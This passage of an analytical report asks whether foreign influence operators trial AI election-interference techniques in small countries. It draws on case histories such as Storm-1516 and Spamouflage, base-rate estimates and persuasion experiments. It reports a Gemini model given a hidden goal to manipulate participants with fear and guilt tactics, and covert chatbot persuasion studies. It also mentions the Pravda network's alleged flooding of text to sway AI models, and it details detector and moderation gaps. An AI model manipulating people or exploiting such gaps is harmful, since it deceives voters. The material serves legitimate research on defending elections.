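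Attribution is also hardest for the operations that would matter most to the testing-ground claim. Dhiver told IRIS that VIGINUM had detected four cases of foreign digital interference in France's municipal elections of March 2026. Known pro-Russian operations, including Storm-1516, were behind two, while the other two used new methods. Researchers can recognise Storm-1516 because they have years of its websites, accounts and habits to compare. A group testing a new technique in a small country might have no such history, and its first attempt could remain unattributed until it used the technique again elsewhere.

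## Whether techniques appear in small countries first

If small countries are proving grounds, new techniques should appear there before they reach larger countries. For each of eight techniques, the table lists the earliest documented use in an election by a foreign actor whom researchers have identified. Size refers to the electorate voting in that election, even if much of the audience lived elsewhere.

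| Technique | First documented use in an election | Registered voters | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned news sites | France, 2017, by an Iran-aligned network | About 47 million | Germany and five other countries from 2022, about the war in Ukraine |
| AI news presenters | Taiwan, 2024, by Spamouflage | 19.5 million | English videos about the United States, late 2022 |
| Cloned voice just before a vote | Taiwan, 2024, by Spamouflage | 19.5 million | Slovakia, 2023, by an unknown maker |
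| Staged or deepfaked accusers | United States, 2024, by Storm-1516 | Over 150 million | Texas Senate race, 2026 |
| Fake local news sites | United States, 2024, by Storm-1516 | Over 150 million | Germany and Moldova, 2025; France and Armenia, 2026 |
| Cloned reference sites | Armenia, 2026, by the SDA | 2.5 million | German database built at about the same time |
| Content aimed at chatbots | No reliable date | – | Many languages at once |
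| Paid amplifier accounts | No reliable date | – | Armenia, 2026, among others |

Of the six techniques with a date, three began in small electorates and three in large ones. With the cutoff at 10 million, Taiwan counts as large and Armenia is the only small electorate left. No operator in the table is known to have taken a technique from a small electorate to a larger one. But several entries depend on how strictly one defines a first use.

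### Cloned news sites

Cloned news sites were in use before Doppelgänger made them famous in 2022. *Burned After Reading* (2019), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a network that had been active since 2016. Citizen Lab named it Endless Mayfly and has moderate confidence that it is aligned with Iran. The operators registered 72 web addresses that were easy to mistake for real ones, mostly those of news outlets. They copied an outlet's design, published a false story and spread the link through invented journalists and activists on Twitter. Once the story had attracted attention, they deleted it and redirected the link to the genuine outlet.

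One of the clones copied the Belgian newspaper Le Soir and claimed that Saudi Arabia was financing Emmanuel Macron, then a candidate for the French presidency, according to BuzzFeed News' *An Iranian Disinformation Operation Impersonated Dozens Of Media Outlets*. Although the newspaper was Belgian, the election at stake was in France, a large country. The story circulated on far-right French sites, and Marion Maréchal-Le Pen, a National Front member of parliament, tweeted a link to it.

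Endless Mayfly also changed its methods repeatedly. It moved from its own fake sites to articles on websites that accept public contributions, then to Twitter bots and private messages to journalists. Citizen Lab could not tell whether the operators were reacting to exposure, following a plan or experimenting. If they were experimenting, they did so on their intended audience. The network mostly attacked Saudi Arabia. Over half of the recorded clicks on its shortened links came from there, and about a fifth came from the United States.

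Doppelgänger also started with large countries. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab, identified more than 50 web addresses that imitated 17 news outlets. The operation had been running since at least May 2022, mostly in German, followed by Italian, French, English, Latvian, Ukrainian and Russian. Latvia was the only small country among its six main targets, and nothing suggests that it came first. All the clones identified in ISD's *Pro-Kremlin Network Impersonates Legitimate Websites and Floods Social Media with Lies* had addresses registered between 6 June and 23 August. Some of the German articles were visible only to visitors in Germany. The content was about the war and sanctions, so these sites do not count as a first use in an election.

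One item did move between countries. In July 2022 a clone of the news agency RBC Ukraine ran a poll asking readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. About ten days later a fake version of the German tabloid Bild reported that 68 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to live in Russia. The Ukrainian poll provided material for a story aimed at Germans, rather than a test of a technique to be launched in Germany, and Ukraine is not a small country. The operators do not seem to have been interested in real answers. Alaphilippe and colleagues report that, in similar polls on a Bild clone, the page's code contained the results before anybody voted, and the percentages added up to only 95.

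### AI presenters and cloned voices

Spamouflage used AI news presenters in propaganda about the United States before they first appeared in an election, in Taiwan. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes two videos from late 2022, more than a year before the Taiwanese vote. Both were narrated in English and carried the logo of an invented broadcaster, Wolf News. One accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other called for cooperation between China and the United States.

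Graphika, a company that studies online networks, first assumed that the presenters were paid actors. Its analysts then found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which one of the presenters introduces himself as an avatar. Spamouflage had almost certainly made its videos with software from the British company Synthesia, whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. Graphika had never before seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people. None of Spamouflage's videos had more than 300 views, and Graphika did not establish how many of the viewers were American.

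Neither video concerned an election, so the table gives Taiwan as the first use. If any political use counted, the first use of AI presenters would be in the United States, and only two of the six techniques would have started in small electorates. The looser definition is arguably the fairer test, because an operator that wanted to try out AI presenters in private before showing them to Americans would hardly have begun with videos about American gun violence.

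Within weeks, unidentified actors used the same software to make videos about Burkina Faso. They could copy the technique this quickly because the tools are commercial products. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) predicted in April that any sophisticated deepfake used in the November election would probably be made with software not yet on sale. A technique that depends on new software will tend to appear first in an election held soon after the software's release, whatever the size of the country.

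Voice cloning is the best example for supporters of the testing-ground claim. Spamouflage used it to fake an endorsement by Terry Gou that appeared on the day Taiwan voted. If a foreign actor made the Slovak recording, that would count as the first use instead, in an even smaller electorate, and two of the six techniques would have started below the 10 million line.

Microsoft also notes that people are good at spotting a fake of someone they have seen many times, so AI content may be more convincing when it shows an unfamiliar person or comes from a region the audience knows little about. Fakes might therefore work better in less prominent places, but the same reasoning applies to obscure subjects in large countries, such as local election workers, Microsoft's own example.

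### The false accusation against Tim Walz

Storm-1516 has the best-documented sequence of targets of any operation. Microsoft described its usual method in April 2024. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist makes a claim on a video channel created for the purpose, and apparently unconnected websites, some of them in the Middle East and Africa, then report it. After days or weeks, Americans repeat the claim without knowing where it came from. At the time, most of the stories were about Ukraine, but Americans were already a main audience. The operation also published in Finnish, so it was trying to reach at least one small country, though Microsoft does not suggest that it started there.

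Researchers at Clemson University counted at least 52 false stories from Storm-1516 between August 2023 and early October 2024, according to PolitiFact. By autumn 2024 the operation was regularly attacking Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz. In early September a woman calling herself Alicia Brown claimed on video that Harris had injured her in a 2011 hit-and-run. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign* reports that the woman was an actor and that the story appeared on the website of an invented San Francisco news outlet.

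Then, in October, at least four separate accusations of sexual misconduct against Walz, a former high school teacher, circulated within two weeks, according to CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say*.

| October 2024 | Claim | Evidence of a Russian role |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An anonymous man says Walz abused him when he was an exchange student | John Mark Dougan conducted the interview |
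| 12 | An X user suggests misconduct during school trips to China | None found |
| 13 | An X account called "Black Insurrectionist" posts screenshots of supposed emails | None found |
| 16 | A man calling himself Matthew Metro, a former student, says Walz assaulted him | The video matches Storm-1516's style |

The first story was quickly discredited. The anonymous man claimed to have come from Kazakhstan on a US government exchange programme, which had no record of any Kazakh student in the area's schools between 2000 and 2020. Dougan offered a visa and a certificate as proof, but the date of birth did not match the man's stated age and the certificate had the wrong logo.

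The last story was much more successful, partly because it used the name of a real former student. The Washington Post found the real Matthew Metro, who said he had never met Walz and was not the man in the video. By then one post of the video had over 4.3 million views, according to a WIRED article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, told WIRED there was "little doubt" that Storm-1516 was responsible.

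On 22 October an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that Russian actors had "created and amplified" the false content (Axios, *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz*, 2024). This does not mean that every accusation came from Russia. Linvill connected at least two of the four accusations to Storm-1516, and CBS News treats the account that posted the emails as a separate case.

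It is less certain that the video was a deepfake. Axios called it one, but *Deepfake or cheapfake?* (Williams, 2024), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, found that experts disagreed. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University in Wellington, thought it was probably AI-generated. He noted that the man's upper and lower teeth sometimes merged and his eyebrows moved at the wrong moments. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media at Berkeley, ran the video through models trained to detect fake voices, faces and lip movements. He found only minor signs of AI in the audio and none in the face, and thought an impersonator was more likely.

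If Farid is right, the Walz video is a first use of a staged accuser, not a deepfaked one. That would make it a weaker example of AI-enabled interference, but it still wouldn't support the testing-ground claim. Storm-1516's campaigns against Armenia began in spring 2025, according to DFRLab, about half a year after the accusations against Walz. By then the operation had also interfered in elections with large electorates, including the European Parliament election, France's early parliamentary election and Germany's federal election, according to EDMO's summary of VIGINUM's findings.

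### Fake local news sites and other techniques

Storm-1516's fake news sites followed a similar path. Dougan's DC Weekly was publishing false stories for Americans by late 2023, and its story about Volodymyr Zelensky's yacht reached Senator Thom Tillis, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and JD Vance, according to Lyndell. By April 2024, Doppelgänger was running American political sites, including one called "50 States of Lie".

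The method reached Germany next, around the federal election of February 2025, as Šlerka describes in *Hacking Democracy* (2025). It reached Moldova later that year, when a set of social media accounts systematically shared articles from Storm-1516 and a partner organisation. Some of the accounts posed as fans of famous people such as Ivanka Trump, according to Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*.

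The clearest evidence of reuse comes from 2026, and the reuse went from a large country to a small one. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) found 56 Storm-1516 web addresses that carried stories against Armenia's prime minister or in favour of Russia. Seventeen of them had previously hosted fake news sites aimed at the French municipal elections. The operator probably reused them to save money or effort.

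Cloned reference sites are the exception. The Social Design Agency's Armenian encyclopedias were online before any German ones that reporters could find, so the first known use was in Armenia. But the agency had already built its German database, so this is a weak example of a trial.

Another possible exception is Storm-1516's use of Facebook advertisements, which Gnida Project noticed shortly before the Armenian election and described in *Disinformation update*. If these were the operation's first, it began using them in a small country. They are not in the table because buying advertisements is not an AI technique and Russian operators had done it long before. The Internet Research Agency bought Facebook advertisements around the American election of 2016, and Doppelgänger bought them in Germany, France and Italy in 2022. Storm-1516 could still have been using Armenia to test whether its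 advertisements would get past Facebook's reviewers. Similar advertisements in a later American or French campaign would be the first example of this actor moving a method from a small electorate to a large one.

Nobody has established when operators first wrote content to influence chatbots. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, suspects the Pravda network of flooding the internet with low-quality text to influence AI models (EEAS 2026). The network publishes in many languages at once, so it may not have targeted any one country first. Intent is also hard to prove. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident when chatbots repeated the false accusation against James Talarico in 2026.

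The use of paid amplifiers has no clear starting point either. Most of Doppelgänger's engagement in 2022 came from fake likes it had bought. ISD (2026) found that many of the X influencers who had spread Storm-1516's stories also shared other pro-Russian content about Armenia in 2026. The influencers already had followers by then, but it is not known when anyone first paid them.

### How many first uses chance would produce

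New techniques would often appear first in small countries even if nobody practised there, because most elections take place in them. If a share p of all elections are in small countries and each new technique first appears at a random election, the chance that k techniques all appear first in small countries is pᵏ.

The year 2024 is a good basis for estimating p because four of the six dated techniques come from it. The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA counted over 70 elections that year (Desmarais (2025)), and the UN estimated that 3.7 billion people in more than 70 countries could vote (Euronews (2024)). Neither figure separates small electorates from large ones, but only fifteen countries with more than 20 million registered voters held national elections: Algeria, Bangladesh, France, India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Mexico, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, South Korea,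 the United Kingdom, the United States and Venezuela.

With a total of 70 electorates, 55 were small, so p is about 0.79. Six techniques in a row would then appear first in small electorates about 24 per cent of the time, even if nobody were piloting techniques there. Lowering the cutoff from 20 million voters to 10 million excludes roughly nine countries, among them Taiwan, Romania, Ghana, Sri Lanka and Mozambique. That reduces p to about 0.66 and the chance of six in a row to about 8 per cent.

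These shares are approximate because organisations count elections differently. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a tracker of election deepfakes, gives a total of more than 60 countries. A total of 60 would reduce the shares to 75 and 60 per cent. The European Parliament election changes the shares little however it is counted, because 22 of the EU's 27 national electorates are also small.

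Three of the six techniques started in small electorates, fewer than the four or five we would expect if each had started in an election chosen at random.

However, operators target their enemies, which are often large countries. The EEAS figures offer a rough way to allow for this. The service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and published the number for each of the 15 most targeted countries. Ukraine had 112, France 107, Moldova 94, Germany 71 and the United States 51. The 15 figures add up to 599 because one incident can target several countries. The small electorates among the 15, Moldova, Armenia, Belgium, Syria, Romania and Côte d'Ivoire, account for 170 of these, or 28 per cent. Without Romania and Syria, which are above the 10 million threshold, the share is 24 per cent.

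| Basis for comparison | Size limit | Share in small electorates | Expected first uses out of six | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections in 2024 | 20 million | 79% | 4.7 | 3 |
| Elections in 2024 | 10 million | 66% | 3.9 | 1 |
| EEAS incidents in 2025 | 20 million | 28% | 1.7 | 3 |
| EEAS incidents in 2025 | 10 million | 24% | 1.4 | 1 |

Small electorates thus have fewer first uses than their share of elections would predict. At the 20 million line, they have more first uses than their share of incidents would predict, which is the only result in the table that leans towards the testing-ground claim. This evidence is weak, because if 28 per cent of new techniques appeared first in small electorates, three or more out of six would still do so about 23 per cent of the time. The difference also depends entirely on Taiwan and disappears at the 10 million line.

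Even these comparisons overstate the strength of the evidence. Both first uses in Taiwan came from one operator in one election, as did both in the United States, so the six techniques represent only four separate choices of target: France, the United States, Taiwan and Armenia. The incident figures have a separate weakness because they cover all of an operator's work in a country. If Russia were testing techniques in Moldova, those tests would already be among Moldova's 94 incidents and would raise the number of first uses expected there.

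### What international datasets add

A larger collection of cases could avoid some of these problems, but none of the existing ones records the order in which techniques appeared.

The IPIE database has the broadest coverage of AI in elections, with 215 incidents from 2024. A scientific panel checked the results. Ninety per cent of the incidents involved creating content, such as audio, images or posts, and sources described 69 per cent as harmful. IPIE traced a fifth of the incidents, about 43, to foreign actors, which is fewer than one for each of the 50 countries.

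Four-fifths of the countries, or 40, had at least one incident. No more than 15 of these can have had large electorates, so at least 25 were small. AI was clearly common in small countries' elections in 2024, but it was common almost everywhere else too. IPIE calls the harmful uses widespread, while experts who spoke to Desmarais thought AI-generated content had mattered less than people expected. Both can be true, since a count of incidents doesn't measure how many voters they persuaded. The data start in January 2024, after AI presenters and the Slovak recording had appeared.

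The German Marshall Fund's tracker begins on 1 September 2023, about a month before Slovakia voted. The Fund chose that date because the Slovak recording was one of the first widely reported cases. A small country therefore appears among the earliest entries partly because the tracker leaves out everything before that date. The tracker also excludes AI-generated text, covers mainly English-language media, and includes a deepfake only if it attracts international coverage or a fact-check. A small country's first deepfake could easily miss that threshold, even though a similar one in the United States would almost certainly meet it.

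EEAS looks only for foreign interference. It attributed 29 per cent of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. The other 65 per cent have no confirmed operator, but they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The incidents involved some 10,500 websites and social media accounts, and 88 per cent of the recorded posts and other items came from X. EEAS says this is partly because X's data is easier to obtain than that of most platforms.

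Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025, or 27 per cent of the total. According to EEAS, synthetic audio is no longer experimental, and both Storm-1516 and Operation Overload have moved from generic AI voices to cloned ones. EEAS does not say in which countries the 147 incidents took place, so its figures cannot show whether the increase began in small ones. Operators also have little left to test once a technique is routine.

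EEAS says that Russia accompanied drone incursions and sabotage in Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Estonia with information campaigns meant partly to test responses. Three of those four countries are small. But EEAS describes a test of how governments and the public react to physical provocation, and doesn't link it to an election or to a larger country that Russia planned to target later.

Its coverage also has gaps, and the service acknowledges that it does not monitor every region or language. Africa is probably the largest gap. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that English-language research on AI and disinformation concentrates on American events and pays little attention to Africa. There may also be less AI disinformation to find in Africa, where only 36 per cent of people used the internet in 2025,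 compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous networks of AI agents were running influence operations at scale anywhere.

Coverage of the Pacific islands has a similar gap. Microsoft lists them among the main targets of Chinese cyber and influence operations, and their electorates are among the smallest in the world. But none of the first uses in the table comes from the region, and no Pacific country is among the 15 that EEAS found most targeted. A Chinese operator who wanted to test techniques unobserved would have good reason to do so there. Only six techniques are dated, so one overlooked case in Africa or the Pacific could raise the number first used in small countries from three to four.

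## What experiments show about learning from a small electorate

An undiscovered trial on a Pacific island would be useful to an operator elsewhere only if its lessons applied to other voters. The trial could test persuasion, which is whether a fake or a conversation changes what people think or how they vote. It could also test delivery, which is whether the operator can produce material cheaply, get people to see it and keep its accounts online.

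### One experiment in three countries

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published the most useful comparison of persuasion across countries in *Nature* in December 2025. Ahead of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they asked people to rate the main candidates before and after chatting with an AI model that was randomly assigned to argue for one of them. The Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which adapted its arguments to their stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

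| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2025 | Poland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over 2,300 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Time before the vote | About two months | One week | Two weeks |
| Shift among opponents, in points out of 100 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump | About 10 | About 10 |

Accounts differ on the figure for Trump. A Cornell University article, Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), gives 1.51 points, while Czarnek gave 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The Polish result was about two and a half times the American effect for Harris and at least four times the one for Trump. An operator who had measured the effect in Poland and expected the same in the United States would have greatly overestimated it.

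404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* notes that it is hard to pinpoint why the effects differed so much. The Canadian and Polish experiments took place closer to the vote, and most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that chatbots may matter more where people have not yet made up their minds. The same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs supports this explanation. Its effects reached double digits, according to Vargiu and Nai. The results therefore varied about as much within the United States as between countries.

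The study shows that the size of an effect in one country can be a poor guide to its size in another, even when both are large democracies. It cannot show whether small electorates differ from large ones, because Canada and Poland each have more than 25 million voters.

A second study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. Others read cards that favoured one side. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in 5 of 14.

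These comparisons measured how often people changed their views or took an action, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards. The policies also differed between countries. The study is therefore better evidence that people respond differently across countries than that AI itself is more persuasive in some of them.

The study also suggests that operators may not be able to judge how well a message works by how manipulative it looks. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, 30.3 per cent of its replies on public policy contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent without that instruction. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on that topic.

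In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined studies comparing AI with human persuaders. They estimated that about 76 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An operator who relied on a single trial in Moldova or Armenia would not know which features of that setting had produced the result.

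### Lessons that operators can read in a journal

Some findings hold in several countries. The chatbots in the *Nature* study relied mainly on factual claims, some of them inaccurate. Preventing them from using facts reduced their persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. An operator could learn this from the published study without running a trial.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Britain. The study compared several AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. AI shifted people's views on policy by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for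 Save the Children.

Speed and volume seem to explain much of this advantage. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The coaching also shows how hard it is to learn persuasion from experience. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. An operator who watches an election from abroad gets much poorer feedback than the debaters did.

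### Volunteers and voters

Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A voter who scrolls past a fake video may look at it for two seconds, cannot ask it questions, and may see a correction right afterwards. Researchers also assign arguments at random, whereas in a real campaign much of a fake's audience may already agree with it. Only about a third of the American effect in the *Nature* study remained after a month.

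Not all of these differences make a deepfake in a real election less effective than a chatbot. A deepfake depends on people believing it is genuine, and someone who believes a recording of a politician buying votes might change sides without hearing any argument. Chatbot experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much a convincing deepfake can influence voters.

Experiments can show how much an effect shrinks outside a survey. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The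 other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly basic income 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while a single open conversation moved it 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Only a third of the first group had discussed basic income with the chatbot after five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered the subject. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. But people whose earlier chats offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they had more than twice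 as many persuasive conversations.

This experiment tested a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, not fake accounts, and it covered one American policy. Still, the effect fell from 21 points to 1 even though the kind of voter, the subject and the language stayed the same. An operator who moved from a campaign about Armenian politicians to one about American politicians would change all three.

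Opinions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, which is usually what an operator wants to change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that, in a study of 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI led people to take real actions such as signing petitions. But findings about attitudes may not apply well to behaviour, according to its introduction.

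### Why an election result is a poor measure

An operator could realistically hope for only small effects, which are hard to detect. This limits an election's value as a test, even though it records what millions of people actually did.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a campaign raised a candidate's support from 50 to 51 per cent. In a proper experiment, the operator would randomly assign people to two groups and show the material to only one of them. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. The number of people needed in each group is then:

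n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the candidate's support in the two groups, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 per cent standards. If support is 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other, each group needs about 39,000 people, though detecting a larger difference takes far fewer.

| Shift from 50 per cent | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | About 39,000 |
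| 5 points | About 1,560 |
| 10 points | About 385 |
| 21 points | About 80 |

Velez and colleagues estimated the covert campaign's effect at 1 percentage point, based on 2,566 people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The campaign could have done anything from backfiring slightly to moving almost four voters in a hundred. The researchers did detect a small effect on a finer scale that combined three questions, but election results show only how people voted.

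The calculation also assumes that everyone in the first group sees the material. If a fake reaches 3 per cent of voters and moves them by 10 points, the national result changes by only 0.3 points. Detecting that change would take about 436,000 people in each group.

Even Armenia has enough voters for such an experiment. The main obstacle is that an operator has no untouched group to compare with, because the whole electorate lives through the same campaign. SKEMA Publika's *Des cartes sans destination* (2026) argues that analysts can assess digital influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with how they would probably have behaved without it. Opinion polls are too inaccurate to provide that comparison. Slovakia's exit polls put the wrong party first, and researchers still disagree about the fake recording's effect.

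An operator could create a comparison group by campaigning only in randomly chosen towns. If changes in a party's vote share since the last election varied between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 1-point effect would take about 390 towns in each group. Moldova has roughly 900 towns and communes, so the trial would be just about possible there. It would suit vote-buying much better than deepfakes, because an organiser can choose which towns receive cash but can't keep a video from spreading to other towns. Reporters have not described such a design in the leaked plans.

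### What operators can observe

Delivery is much easier to measure. Operators know what they spent, can see when a platform removes their accounts, and can search the press for their stories. They can also read view counts, although bots can inflate these. Most of the operations that companies have exposed reached few people.

A test of delivery can also be small. Suppose an operator compares two ways of setting up fake accounts, and a platform removes 40 per cent of one kind within a week and 20 per cent of the other. By the same formula, about 80 accounts of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

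Press coverage is even more visible. Thomas Rid, who studied hacked material from Doppelgänger, argued on the Lawfare podcast that anxious Western reporting gave the campaign its biggest boost. But a story that Armenian journalists repeat won't necessarily interest German ones, so operators would learn mainly about the press in the country where they ran the test.

### Moderation and detection in smaller languages

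Lessons about moderation carry over less well because platforms don't protect every language equally, though smaller languages are not always worse off. INACH, a network that campaigns against online hate, has collected Meta's figures on how many people review Facebook and Instagram content in each EU language. Dividing these figures by the number of registered voters gives a rough comparison.

| Language and country | Reviewers | Reviewers per million voters |
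|---|---|---|
| Slovak, Slovakia | 49 | 11 |
| German, Germany | 470 | 8 |
| Hungarian, Hungary | 44 | 6 |
| Romanian, Romania | 74 | 4 |
| Polish, Poland | 112 | 4 |

By this measure, Slovakia had more reviewers than Germany. The comparison is approximate because people also speak these languages in other countries, such as Romanian in Moldova and German in Austria. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses a better basis, the number of posts. The Media Leader reports that X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although Italian had 78 times as many posts.

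The absolute number of reviewers still matters in the last hours before a vote. Meta had only four reviewers for Latvian and one for Maltese, too few to cover every hour of the day. A fake might stay up overnight in Latvia for that reason alone, and its makers could not infer from that how long it would last in Germany.

Automatic detection varies too. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) tested software that identifies AI-written text in seven Central European languages. They describe existing detectors, mostly built for English, as almost unusable in other languages. But detectors they trained on Czech and German text worked well in Slovak without any Slovak training examples. Given one human text and one AI text in Slovak, these detectors would rate the AI text as more likely to be AI-written about 97 per cent of the time. The AI texts came from older models, including GPT-3.5, so text from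 newer models may be harder to detect. Still, if an operator found that nobody in Slovakia could detect AI-written posts, defenders might be able to close that gap before the next election.

Detectors of fake audio can perform poorly in widely spoken languages as well as small ones. In *SpeechFake* (2025), researchers trained detectors on English and Chinese speech and tested them in 46 languages. The detectors performed noticeably worse in languages that were not in their training data, and French and Hindi were among the worst affected. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) likewise classes Tamil and Kiswahili, each with tens of millions of speakers, as "low-resource" because developers have little data to train on.

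The source of a recording can matter as much as its language. *XMAD-Bench* (2025) reports that six detectors of fake Romanian speech were at least 98 per cent accurate on recordings similar to their training data, but only 48 to 78 per cent accurate on unfamiliar recordings. Most of the detectors still tended to score fakes higher than real speech, but their cut-off between the two no longer worked. A cloned voice that got past a Romanian detector might therefore have done so because the cloning software was new. The operator could have tested that software privately on a detector for any language.

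### Testing on the large target itself

Chinese operators seem to have preferred to question Americans directly. Microsoft found fake American accounts polling their followers. The accounts were part of an effort that began before the 2022 midterms, and they asked such questions more often in 2023 and early 2024.

These polls were unreliable because only people who came across a fake partisan account could answer. But a Microsoft spokesperson said some of the accounts had doubled or tripled their followers since the company first detected them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China-backed operatives used fake social profiles to gauge US political division* (2024).

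A proper experiment on Americans would not cost much either. Hackenburg and colleagues paid members of the public £12 an hour to act as persuaders. At that rate, a 15-minute test with 770 Americans, enough to detect a 10-point effect, would cost about £2,300. A sanctioned firm would need a front company to recruit them, but the Russian organisation ANO Dialog has already run surveys in the United States. The test would have the usual weaknesses of a survey experiment, but it would use the right voters and include a comparison group.

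An operator is therefore much more likely to learn about delivery than about persuasion from a small electorate. It could practise running accounts, making videos quickly and getting advertisements past reviewers, then use those skills elsewhere. It could also practise in a large country, so the main advantage of a small one would be that fewer researchers might be watching. The operator would lose that advantage if the trial attracted attention, as Storm-1516's work in Armenia did.

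## What small-country incidents have predicted for larger democracies

Defenders can learn from an incident abroad even if the people who ran it learned nothing. If a fake fails in Armenia, Americans can still study what it looked like, how it spread and which accounts shared it. Since 2023, several writers have used incidents in Slovakia, Taiwan and Moldova to forecast what would happen in larger countries, and some of their forecasts were specific enough to check.

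### Microsoft's forecast after Taiwan

In April 2024, three months after Taiwan's presidential election, Microsoft predicted what China would do around the coming elections in India, South Korea and the United States. Neither its report nor the accompanying blog post calls Taiwan a "dry run", though many people know the forecast by that phrase. The Taipei Times reported that Microsoft said China would try to disrupt the three elections "after making a dry run with the presidential poll in Taiwan", wording that came from the Guardian's article about the forecast. The blog post's headline says that China "tests" voters, referring to American voters.

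Microsoft predicted that China would, "at a minimum", create and amplify AI-generated content that served its interests in these elections, but said the effect on audiences "remains low". In a blog post, Microsoft added that such content was unlikely to affect results, though it might become more effective later.

An analyst could have made much the same forecast from cases other than Taiwan's election. During 2023, Spamouflage had posted hundreds of messages in Korean about Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and had suggested that the US government caused a train derailment in Kentucky. Canada's government had disclosed a campaign against members of parliament that used AI-altered videos of a Chinese dissident.

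The American part of the forecast can be checked against the regular updates that US intelligence agencies published that autumn. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said in *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that pro-China accounts were using AI news presenters and AI-generated profile pictures to stir up arguments about drug use, immigration and abortion, but that China was not using AI "for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes". ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) repeated that China was not trying to influence the presidential race. According to Matishak's *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026), a later classified review found that Beijing had targeted specific races.

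Microsoft's forecast was therefore right if it meant that China would spread AI content about divisive subjects in an election year, but wrong if it meant AI content intended to change who became president. The published findings on the other races don't mention AI. The updates cover only the American vote, so they don't show whether the forecast was right for India or South Korea. South Korea voted less than a week after Microsoft published the forecast.

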